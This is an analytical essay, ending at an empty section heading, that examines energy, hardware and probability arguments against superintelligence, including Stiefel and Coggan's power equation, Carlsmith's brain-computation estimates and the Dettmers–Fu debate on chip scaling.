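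Reversible computers are hard to build. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip made by the British company Vaire that reuses some of its energy in later operations. Kahn (2025) reported in May that Vaire expected to halve the electricity needed for many computations, a claim that nobody had independently verified. In a test that August, the chip used about 30 per cent less energy than a standard processor, according to TechRadar. This modest saving leaves the chip far above the Landauer limit.

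All present computers use far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum needed to erase one bit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that AI hardware now performs about 10¹² FLOP per joule in practice. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.) Each operation therefore uses about 10⁻¹² joules, or about 350 million times the Landauer limit. An argument that AI needs too much energy must therefore rest on how inefficient today's machines are, or on how much computation intelligence takes.

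### Stiefel and Coggan's equation

Stiefel and Coggan put the argument into an equation:

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

E(ASI) is the power that an artificial superintelligence needs, and E(brain) is the power of one human brain. The factor f is how many times more power a computer uses than a brain for the same computation. G is the size of the group of people the machine must outdo, and s is the margin by which it must outdo them.

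They set E(brain) at 12 watts, f at 2.7 × 10¹³, G at 8 × 10⁹ and s at 3. They chose 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human one. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 per cent of the Sun's output. If the machine has to outdo only one person, G is 1 and the result is 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts. That is still almost 50 times humanity's total energy use, which is about 2 × 10¹³ watts.

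The enormous factor f comes from a study of mice.

1. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated a cortical circuit of 10 million neurons in great biological detail. The computer drew about 270 kilowatts and took more than 8 hours to simulate one second of activity.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so a simulation at the same slow pace would draw 2.7 gigawatts.
3. Stiefel and Coggan compare this with the 12 watts of a real brain and state that the brain is 9 × 10⁸ times more efficient.
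4. The simulation ran about 30,000 times slower than life, so a machine that kept pace with a brain would need about 30,000 times as much power. Multiplying 9 × 10⁸ by 30,000 gives 2.7 × 10¹³.

Step 3 contains an arithmetic error: 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 2.25 × 10⁸, a quarter of the stated figure. Correcting it lowers f to about 6.8 × 10¹² and the two results to 1.9 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts. The second result is still twelve times humanity's energy use, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion. Step 4 seems reasonable, and even favorable to computers, since it assumes the work would divide perfectly among more processors.

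Stiefel and Coggan softened their conclusion before publication. In a preprint, they described a "hard limit" that "will prevent" superintelligence on present-day semiconductors. In the published paper, they call superintelligence "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future" on current computer architectures, and suggest that machines made of organic molecules might avoid the problem.

### What the simulation measures

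The corrected figures imply that matching one human brain would take 8.1 × 10¹³ watts. The figure could be this high because the chips are inefficient or because the simulation requires a lot of computation, and these two causes are easy to separate.

At full speed, the hardware used for the mouse circuit performed 1.46 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about 5.4 × 10⁹ FLOP per joule. AI hardware now performs roughly 185 times as many per joule, partly because it calculates with less precise numbers. Chip efficiency therefore accounts for at most a factor of 185 in the energy estimate. The estimate is astronomical because the human version of the simulation would need about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP for each second of thought. This figure comes from applying the requirement premise, that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a person's brain.

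Simulating one kind of machine on another is a poor way to compare their energy efficiency. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to imitate a chip by multiplying two numbers on paper. A 12-watt brain uses 120 joules in that time, while the chip needs about 10⁻¹² joules for the same multiplication. By this method, chips are about 10¹⁴ times more efficient than brains. This comparison and the reverse one, in which a chip simulates a brain, correctly measure the energy used for imitation, but neither shows which machine would use less energy to plan a journey.

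The Landauer limit is another difficulty for the premise. At body temperature, a 12-watt device can erase at most about 4 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a brain performed 4.4 × 10²³ ordinary FLOP each second, and each operation erased even one bit, it would need at least 1,300 watts. So a brain can't be doing that much computation of the kind chips do. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that it computes in some other way, and they do suspect that biological computing is continuous or analogue. But then some of the energy used by a digital simulation goes into translating biology into arithmetic, and a machine that didn't imitate biology wouldn't need that energy.

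The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) calls the hardware requirements for a faithful brain simulation "radically uncertain" and cites an older range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. Stiefel and Coggan regard their own figure as a lower bound, because the mouse simulation leaves out many processes that carry information inside cells. They may be right about simulation, but how much computation a machine needs just to do what people do is a separate question.

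### How much computation could match a brain

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith asked that question for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform, by any method, any cognitive task a brain can perform. He compares this to planning a bridge by studying an existing one. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might need fewer.

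He gives most weight to a method that counts signals. A brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and he estimates that each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. At that rate, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He argues that this range plausibly also covers learning and the processing that determines when neurons fire.

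Another method scales up from the computation that artificial networks use for a task the brain also does. One image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that the network would need 100 times as much computation to be as good as a person, and that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex. He calls both of these estimates "very made-up". The visual cortex contains between 1 and 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the estimate for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Scaling up from networks that imitate the retina gives higher figures, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰.

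The strongest support for Stiefel and Coggan comes from research on single neurons. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found that a very large artificial network was needed to predict precisely what a detailed model of one cortical neuron would do. A whole brain of such networks would need about 10²¹ FLOP per second. That fits Stiefel and Coggan's view that neurons are complicated, but it is 440 times less than the mouse simulation implies. It may also be more than necessary, because a person's behaviour may not depend on the exact timing of every signal.

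Taking all the methods together, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ below 10 per cent. He consulted over 30 experts, but they disagreed, and he isn't a neuroscientist. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

The table puts his figures into the equation, with hardware that performs 10¹² FLOP per joule and s still set at 3.

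| Computation per brain (FLOP per second) | Basis | One brain | To outdo one person | To outdo humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's signal-counting range | 10 W | 30 W | 0.24 TW |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: probably enough | 1 kW | 3 kW | 24 TW |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's signal-counting range | 100 kW | 300 kW | 2,400 TW |
| 10²¹ | Carlsmith: less than a 10% chance that more is needed | 1 GW | 3 GW | 24 million TW |
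| 4.4 × 10²³ | Mouse simulation, scaled up | 440 GW | 1.3 TW | 10.5 billion TW |

The hardware is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the requirement premise. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, f falls from trillions to about 80, and a machine that outdoes one person needs about as much power as a kettle. Even in the 10²¹ row, it would need 3 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. So the argument that nobody could power such a machine fails for every estimate that Carlsmith takes seriously.

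These figures cover only arithmetic. If a machine also needed roughly one byte of memory per synapse, storage could use more power than calculation. According to Carlsmith's full report for Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, that much memory would require between 3,000 and 30,000 V100s, Nvidia graphics chips that draw 300 watts each. Together they would draw between 1 and 9 megawatts, which is thousands of times more than a kilowatt but at least 40,000 times less than the 440 gigawatts in the last row of the table. This estimate rests on another requirement premise, that a machine must store as much as a brain does.

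Even at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each brain, matching the computation of all eight billion human brains on today's hardware would take 24 terawatts, more than the roughly 20 terawatts that humanity uses for everything. If a superintelligence must think as much as all of humanity at once, today's hardware can't support one.

But a machine may not need to do that much thinking to outperform humanity. Stiefel and Coggan concede that ten people working together don't produce ten times the output of one, yet their equation multiplies by eight billion. Most people spend most of the day on activities such as walking, cooking and talking to their families, and billions of them solve the same everyday problems separately. A machine built to outdo a million full-time researchers would need about 3 gigawatts at Carlsmith's central estimate. It is hard to say whether that machine could surpass everything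 humanity can do together, but the equation doesn't show that it would need as much computation as eight billion brains to do so.

### Does equal intelligence need equal computation?

Stiefel and Coggan defend their premise by comparing thinking to pulling a cart. A car and an ox are built very differently, but they do the same work to move the cart a given distance. Stiefel and Coggan think simplified neurons and clever code can't produce true intelligence, because clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable enough.

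The analogy doesn't hold for computation. The force and the distance determine the work needed to pull a cart, but the amount of computation needed to solve most problems depends on the method. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million in order takes 999,999 additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer in three operations.

Stiefel and Coggan might accept this for sums and deny it for general intelligence. They don't count success in limited domains, such as navigating a maze or writing text, and say that a machine must match the highest human abilities, including agency and adaptation. If a machine did all that with a millionth of the computation, their premise would be false as a prediction. If the premise is instead part of their definition of intelligence, it doesn't limit what a machine could do with little computation. That is what matters for most purposes, including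 assessing the dangers of an AI takeover, which their paper discusses.

They concede that an emulation without precise biological detail might use a thousand times less energy than a simulation, but say that this wouldn't solve the problem. It would nearly solve it for a machine that must outdo one person, because it would reduce their figure to 9.7 × 10¹¹ watts, slightly less than the 1.2 × 10¹² watts they give for US generating capacity. Correcting the arithmetical slip would cut the figure to about a fifth of that capacity.

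The same dispute took place in 2015, when the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, compared with about 10 watts for a brain. He expected computer efficiency to double every three years, so closing the gap would take about 40 doublings, or 120 years.

In *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) replied to Krauss by calculating that computers of the time used about 25 nanojoules per operation on average, so 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. That is more than most estimates of the brain's computation, and he remarks that assuming some number of operations and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". If one operation counts as one FLOP, hardware that performs 10¹² FLOP per joule could now match Krauss's requirement of 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second with 400 megawatts,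 about the power of a large data centre. Most of the reduction comes from using specialised chips instead of the average computer, since good graphics chips of 2016 would already have cut the power to about 16 gigawatts.

Sandberg mainly argues that the energy a task takes depends on the level at which a system carries it out. A person may need an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, and a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules in that time. A 150-watt laptop that sorts the list in ten microseconds uses 0.0015 joules, almost 50 million times less. The person's neurons are fast and efficient, but conscious sorting goes through a slow and very general system. He therefore expects AI that doesn't copy brains to use different and more compressed processes. Simplification can also greatly reduce the computation needed to simulate a brain. One standard model of a neuron's electrical activity needs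 about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond, and a simpler model with similar behaviour needs 13.

Sandberg also estimates the least energy that brain-like activity could require. In one mathematical model, a network of neurons loses about one bit of information for each signal that a neuron sends. With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, the Landauer limit for that loss is roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts. Sandberg's own figure is less than half of this because he uses too low a value for the limit. He calls the bound "very weak", and thermodynamics alone places little constraint on how much energy thinking requires.

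This reply shows that the energy a brain needs is not a minimum for intelligence, but it doesn't prove that general intelligence needs little energy. Sorting is easy for computers, and the learning systems that Sandberg mentions recognised objects or completed word analogies, which are the kind of limited success that Stiefel and Coggan exclude. He accepts that nobody can calculate the real energy requirement until they understand intelligence. Some engineers adopt the brain's requirement as a working assumption. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which designs a space probe run by AI, assumes that human-level AI would use as much power as simulating a brain, which it estimates at between 1 megawatt and 100 gigawatts. That is a cautious way to size a power supply, but it can't show that a machine with a smaller one is impossible.

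### How far efficiency could improve

Even critics who accept the largest requirements have to consider better hardware. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher describes as a rough research note, estimates how much more energy-efficient computing could become. At the Landauer limit, one joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10, so ordinary, irreversible computing could reach at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, ten times better than Sharma's estimate for sustained use, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold before reaching that limit. It expects present kinds of chip to improve only about 200-fold.

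A 200-fold gain in efficiency would reduce the power needed to outdo humanity from 24 terawatts to 120 gigawatts. At the ceiling, it would fall to 800 kilowatts, less than many office buildings can draw. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but thermodynamics doesn't forbid it. If the computing load is taken from the mouse simulation instead, outdoing humanity would still require about 350 terawatts at the ceiling, some 17 times what humanity uses now. So one version of the argument holds despite any improvement in ordinary computing, but it depends on both the largest estimate of the brain's computation and the requirement that one machine outthink everyone at once.

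Forethought also estimates that better software could make training AI more efficient by a factor of about 10¹², though this estimate is much less certain. It assumes that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, which matches Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. It compares this with 10²⁹ FLOP for a hypothetical future model, then multiplies the ratio by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ because human learning is far from ideal. If a brain performed 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning would take more than 10³² FLOP, and the hypothetical model would already be the more efficient learner. The estimate therefore can't persuade anyone who accepts Stiefel and Coggan's premise, because it assumes a much lower figure for the brain.

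Training may be the more serious energy problem. The equation covers only the power needed to run a finished machine, not the energy needed to train it. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP would take about 28 terawatt-hours, or 7 per cent of the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2024. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, note that brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn and adapt over a lifetime. That is a good reason to study how they do it. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, also look to the brain for more energy-efficient designs. But supplying this much energy for training would require money and construction, which a large enough budget can cover.

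### What present AI systems draw

When s and G are both 1, the equation gives the power needed to match one person, which is 8.1 × 10¹³ watts after the correction. Sharma puts the power of all the world's data centres in 2024 at about 4.7 × 10¹⁰ watts, including those that stream video and process payments. If the equation were right, all of them together would have supplied less than a thousandth of the power that one human-level mind requires.

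Individual systems use far less. An Nvidia B200 chip draws about 1 kilowatt, and its successor, the R200, draws between 1.8 and 2.3. A service that runs a leading language model may use a few hundred megawatts, but it answers many people at once. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, 300 megawatts could power the computation of 300,000 brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. Sharma's estimate of the computation per brain is ten times higher, which reduces the number to 30,000. These figures are capacities of chips and buildings, so they don't measure how much energy a model uses for a particular job.

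They are still enough to test the premise on particular abilities. GPT-4.5 passed for a person in most of its short text conversations in Jones and Bergen's experiment, and no model can have drawn more power than all the data centres put together, so a machine didn't need anything like the power of a simulated brain for that ability. Stiefel and Coggan would call this another limited domain. Their example of a harder job is building a footpath, which involves planning a route and using several tools on different materials. They said in 2023 that this took more computing than any AI system could manage. Measuring the power used by a robot's computers while it builds a footpath on unfamiliar ground would test their premise much better than another simulation of a mouse.

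## Arguments from chips and memory

The energy estimates so far mostly counted arithmetic. A chip must also fetch the numbers it works on, and in large AI models this often takes more time and energy than the arithmetic itself. Tim Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, starts from this fact in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He claims that chips have almost stopped improving and that AI will stall before it reaches AGI, though he doesn't claim that a thinking machine would break a law of physics.

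### The cost of moving data

A chip has to charge a wire to send a bit along it, and a longer wire needs more charge. Smaller transistors reduce the energy arithmetic takes, but numbers still have to move from memory to the arithmetic units, and that distance hasn't shrunk nearly as much.

According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell Ultra chip performs up to 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. The chip's memory delivers about 8 × 10¹² bytes a second, so it could do nearly 1,900 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

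A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip must read the model's weights, or connection strengths. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion weights, which take up about 200 gigabytes at 4 bits each. If the chip serves one user, each token requires:

- about 25 milliseconds to read the weights (2 × 10¹¹ bytes at 8 × 10¹² bytes a second)
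- about 0.05 milliseconds to multiply and add (8.1 × 10¹¹ operations at 1.5 × 10¹⁶ a second)

The arithmetic units therefore sit idle 99.8 per cent of the time. Reading the weights also takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Engineers usually estimate that reading this kind of memory takes roughly 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit, or 16 per weight. Even if all of the chip's power, about 1,400 watts, went into arithmetic, the two operations on each weight would take only about 0.2 picojoules.

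The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for everyone. With about 470 users, the arithmetic in this example would take as long as reading the weights. But the chip must also store and read a separate record of each conversation, so the problem returns when conversations are long.

The gap between arithmetic speed and memory has grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 AI chips. Across these chips, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth (the rate at which memory delivers data) doubled every 4 years. Over twelve years, those rates would multiply arithmetic speed by 37 but memory capacity and bandwidth by only 8. Ordinary computers had the same problem earlier, and by about 1995 their processors were often waiting for data, according to the blog post *Where will machine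 learning go after transformers on GPU?* (2024).

### Why Dettmers expects progress to stop

Dettmers's argument has five steps.

1. Computation is physical. A computer has to bring distant pieces of information together before it can combine them, and the cost of doing so rises steeply with distance.
2. Steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources.
3. Better GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI) used to offset this growth. But their performance per cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from features that engineers can add only once.
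4. Developers must now pay the exponential cost themselves, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".
5. AI will therefore not reach AGI.

Dettmers supports step 1 with the example of caches, the small memories inside a processor. Larger caches are slower than smaller ones that use the same technology, because signals have further to travel. He says a designer could easily fit enough arithmetic units on a chip for 10¹⁹ operations a second, but couldn't supply them with data. He also considers the transformer, the design behind today's language models, close to the physical optimum, but gives no calculation for this.

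The one-off features in step 3 include high-bandwidth memory, tensor cores (circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers), and the moves to 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Each halving lets the same memory deliver twice as many numbers, but only two halvings remain between 4 bits and 1. Dettmers, an expert on these formats, expected going below 4 bits to bring only trade-offs, such as saving memory but making computation less efficient. He thought improvements in linking chips within a rack would run out in 2026 or 2027.

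As a hypothetical example of step 2, suppose a model gains five points on a test whenever its developer uses ten times as much computing. Gaining ten points then takes 100 times as much computing, and gaining fifteen takes 1,000 times as much. If the price of computing falls tenfold between one model and the next, each five-point gain costs the same amount of money. Dettmers thinks this is roughly what happened in the past and that it has now ended.

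The historical record doesn't fit this argument well. Epoch AI's growth rates, collected in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, show that the computing used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010, while the 16-bit performance of AI chips has grown about 36 per cent a year. Developers therefore needed three to four times as much chip time each year, even when GPU improvements were supposedly offsetting the growing demand for computing. Exponential growth in chip use isn't new, so it can't explain why progress should stop now.

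A bigger gap lies between steps 4 and 5. An end to scaling in 2027 would rule out AGI only if AGI needs more computing power than developers will have by then. This is the argument's requirement premise, but Dettmers never says how much computing power AGI needs. At its peak, one Blackwell Ultra chip already performs 15 times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's central estimate of what would probably be enough to match a brain, though with very low-precision numbers.

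Dettmers's own work shows that better software can also get more out of the same hardware. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes raising a small open model's score on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, from 0 to 24 per cent. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, scored 25 per cent with comparable tools. Simply replacing garbled function names with the closest real ones raised the small model's score from 0 to 7 per cent. Dettmers would answer that good ideas run out too, because most new ones refine old ones. That may be true, but he would still have to show that they run out before AGI.

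He also argues that digital computing is approaching a limit similar to the one on human brains. In his view, brains can't get any bigger because a pregnant woman couldn't absorb enough food to support both her own brain and a larger one in the fetus. But a data centre's energy supply isn't fixed in the same way, because its owner can connect another power station.

AGI in Dettmers's sense must also do economically useful physical work. A system that matched people at every desk job would fall short of his definition, although it could meet one based on cognitive tasks. He expects robots to have limited impact because data from the physical world are expensive to collect, factories are already automated, and the remaining tasks, such as stitching sleeves to a T-shirt, aren't worth much. This weakens his case, because a machine that fails only at tasks of little value has nearly met an economic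 standard. The remaining tasks may be worth more than he thinks, and a reader commenting on the essay suggested care for elderly people and people with dementia.

### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is an assistant professor at UC San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. According to Together AI's summary of his case in *Research POV* (2025), large training runs often use only about 20 per cent of a chip's arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 per cent. Better software and 4-bit training could recover some of the unused capacity. Fu adds that the models of late 2025 were trained on older chips, so they were poor evidence of what the newest hardware could do.

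The point about older chips is a good answer to anyone who sees a plateau in the latest models. The point about unused capacity is weaker. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, about one year's growth at the recent rate. No real system reaches 100 per cent, and developers can make this gain only once, as with the features on Dettmers's list.

Slow memory also partly explains the low figure for finished models. In the Llama example, a chip serving 30 users at once would use about 6 per cent of its arithmetic capacity, however good its software was. Programmers can serve more users at once or shrink the model, but they can't make the memory faster.

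Fu's expectation about 4-bit arithmetic has held up. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so accuracy depends on scaling the values well, and Nvidia's format does this by giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, report that large models can now be trained and run in 4-bit at close to 16-bit accuracy. In a standard training test, 512 Blackwell Ultra chips finished in 64.6 minutes using 4-bit numbers, 1.9 times faster than Nvidia's previous 8-bit entry. These are Nvidia's own results, but entrants must meet the test's accuracy requirements.

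Conventional chips are still some way from their physical limits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that their energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 per cent a year. At that rate, the 200-fold gain that Forethought thinks possible for present kinds of chip would take about 16 years. These figures concern energy, not price, so they don't refute Dettmers's claim about cost, but they suggest that energy efficiency could keep improving for much longer than a year or two.

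Other designs might reduce the need to move data. The reader who suggested elder care also complained that Dettmers ignores analogue devices such as memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance. A grid of them can multiply and add where the numbers are stored, because the current through each one depends on both its voltage and its resistance. The reader says such devices could be orders of magnitude more efficient, but they have not yet achieved that gain.

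Dettmers and Fu debated their essays in January 2026, in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They disagreed about hardware but agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. Dettmers thinks AGI will never happen but still expects a lot from AI, and both were enthusiastic about agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools. Fu said agents could already help with writing GPU kernels, which he regards as some of the hardest programming work.

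### The forecast so far

Later evidence goes against the claim that performance per cost peaked in 2018. Heffernan reports an Epoch AI estimate from August 2026 that AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023, doubling about every 21 months. Some of that gain may come from number formats with fewer bits, but performance has also risen quickly when the format is fixed. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years. They note that energy use and prices generally rose too, so performance per dollar improved less than performance itself.

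Nvidia says its next platform, Rubin, performs 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Blackwell when training models and 5 times as many when running them. Both platforms use the same 4-bit format, so the gain doesn't come from shortening numbers again. But these are peak arithmetic speeds, and Dettmers rightly says they are of little use unless the memory can supply data fast enough.

His own laboratory has since gone well below 4 bits. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, says that it ran a model with 35 billion weights at 1.5 bits per weight, with high-quality output, at 450 tokens a second on Apple hardware. The model needs about a tenth of the memory it would need at 16 bits. He could call this one of the trade-offs he predicted, because it saves memory but the chip has to unpack the weights before using them. It's still a very good trade when memory is the bottleneck.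 He adds that an agent optimised the kernels after a single command, which fits Fu's view better than the view that the field is running out of improvements.

Data centres have kept growing too. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the world's AI data centres had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But Dettmers is right that growth at this pace can't last. If leading training runs use five times as much computing each year, and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, spending must grow about 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a leading training run would rise from $1 billion to more than $120 billion in four years.

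Supply may limit AI computing before money does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), the chip analyst Dylan Patel says that the main shortage is shifting from power to chip manufacturing, and that memory has become expensive enough to raise the price of phones. He expects the tightest constraint by 2030 to be the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They might cap new AI computing at about 200 gigawatts a year. Each year's addition would still be more than six times all the AI computing that existed at the end of 2025.

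Dettmers's most important prediction is that the models themselves will stop improving much. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150. In *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), it gives OpenAI's newer model 167. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch measured from September 2024. The index doesn't separate the effect of more computing from that of better methods, but its scores show no sign of a plateau.

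His window runs until December 2027, so this verdict is provisional. If the largest training runs stop growing by then and the index flattens, he will have been right about scaling. Even then, he would have shown only that one way of improving AI had run out, which is a much weaker claim than "never".

### A probability instead of a prohibition

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders also worry about the cost of chips, but they accept that AGI is possible and even likely. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent. They define transformative AGI as AI that performs nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. Sanders was working at OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

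They list ten things that must all happen and estimate the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
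| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of all the steps gives 0.4 per cent, although no single step is less likely than 16 per cent. If a more optimistic reader halves the chance of failure at every step, so that 60 per cent becomes 80 and 16 becomes 58, the product is 12 per cent, thirty times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that anything above 10 per cent seems to need unreasonably high inputs, but a reader could accept most of these more optimistic probabilities without being reckless.

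The probabilities of different steps can also depend on the same fact. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. If AGI needs much less computing than that, it will be cheaper to run and need fewer factories. A reader who raises the probability of the running-cost step to 80 per cent for this reason should also raise that of the production step, perhaps to 90 per cent. These two changes raise the total probability from 0.4 to 3.9 per cent.

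Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They say they guarded against this by looking for alternative routes to AGI and by making each estimate conditional on the steps before it. Listing the estimates separately lets critics identify exactly which ones they dispute. The result also depends on the definition of AGI, since someone interested only in mental work might drop the robot step, which raises the result to 0.7 per cent.

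Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 per cent, or one chance in 250. They expect much higher odds after that, so they don't think anything rules it out. If such a system arrived in 2040, it would refute a claim that transformative AGI is impossible. It would not refute their estimate but would count heavily against it, because someone who had said 30 per cent would have given the event 75 times the probability they did. If 2043 passes without one, they will have done only slightly better than that person, because they gave this outcome a probability of 99.6 per cent and the other person gave it 70 per cent.

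## Arguments that intelligence has a ceiling

Some critics accept that machines could match people but deny that machines could far surpass them. They may mean that no mind can be much more capable than a human one, or that AI can't improve itself fast enough to get far ahead of people. These claims are independent, because AI could improve slowly and still end up far beyond people, or it could quickly reach a ceiling near human level.

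### Flattening test scores

Arle argues that intelligence approaches an upper limit and that current AI is already close to it. He points to scores on AI benchmarks, which climb steeply and then level off.

Any score with a maximum of 100 per cent must eventually level off, even if the ability it measures keeps improving. Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly are 1 to 4, and each new version quadruples the odds. The first five versions then score 20, 50, 80, 94 and 98.5 per cent. The gain per version shrinks from 30 points to about 4, even though the odds improve by the same factor each time.

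*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of photographs on which most new models now score near the maximum. ImageNet can no longer separate good models from better ones, but this is a limit of the test rather than of the models. Better evidence for Arle would be a test on which successive models got stuck at 60 per cent while skilled people scored 90. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score was still rising in September 2026.

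### Is human level a natural limit?

Intelligence may still have a theoretical maximum. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, examine how AI might develop after it reaches human level. All of them did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a universal measure of intelligence. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

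The sum runs over every task μ that a computer could set. V is the reward the agent can expect in that task, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is an idealised agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and plans accordingly. No computer can run AIXI, but algorithms can approach it as they get more computing power.

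On this measure, Arle is right that intelligence has an upper limit, but the measure gives no reason to put that limit anywhere near human level. Genewein and colleagues also list practical limits, such as the speed of light, the time that experiments take, imprecise measurements and intractable problems. They warn that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat is possible. For example, no computer will play provably perfect chess, but chess programs beat every human player.

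Genewein and colleagues take more seriously what they call the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, and Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI has improved quickly on benchmarks because those tests cover what people already know, and its progress may slow as it reaches the limits of that knowledge.

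The thought experiment compares one model with the whole of science, which makes it less damaging than it looks. No person who had read only pre-Newtonian books arrived at relativity either. Relativity took more than two centuries of new instruments, experiments and mathematics, and a fair comparison would give the machine the same chance to experiment. Recent mathematical results don't settle whether the barrier exists, because a machine can find a new proof, such as the OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow that Genewein and colleagues mention, using old concepts. A machine that formed a useful new concept from raw measurements would be much better evidence against the barrier.

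### More minds and faster minds

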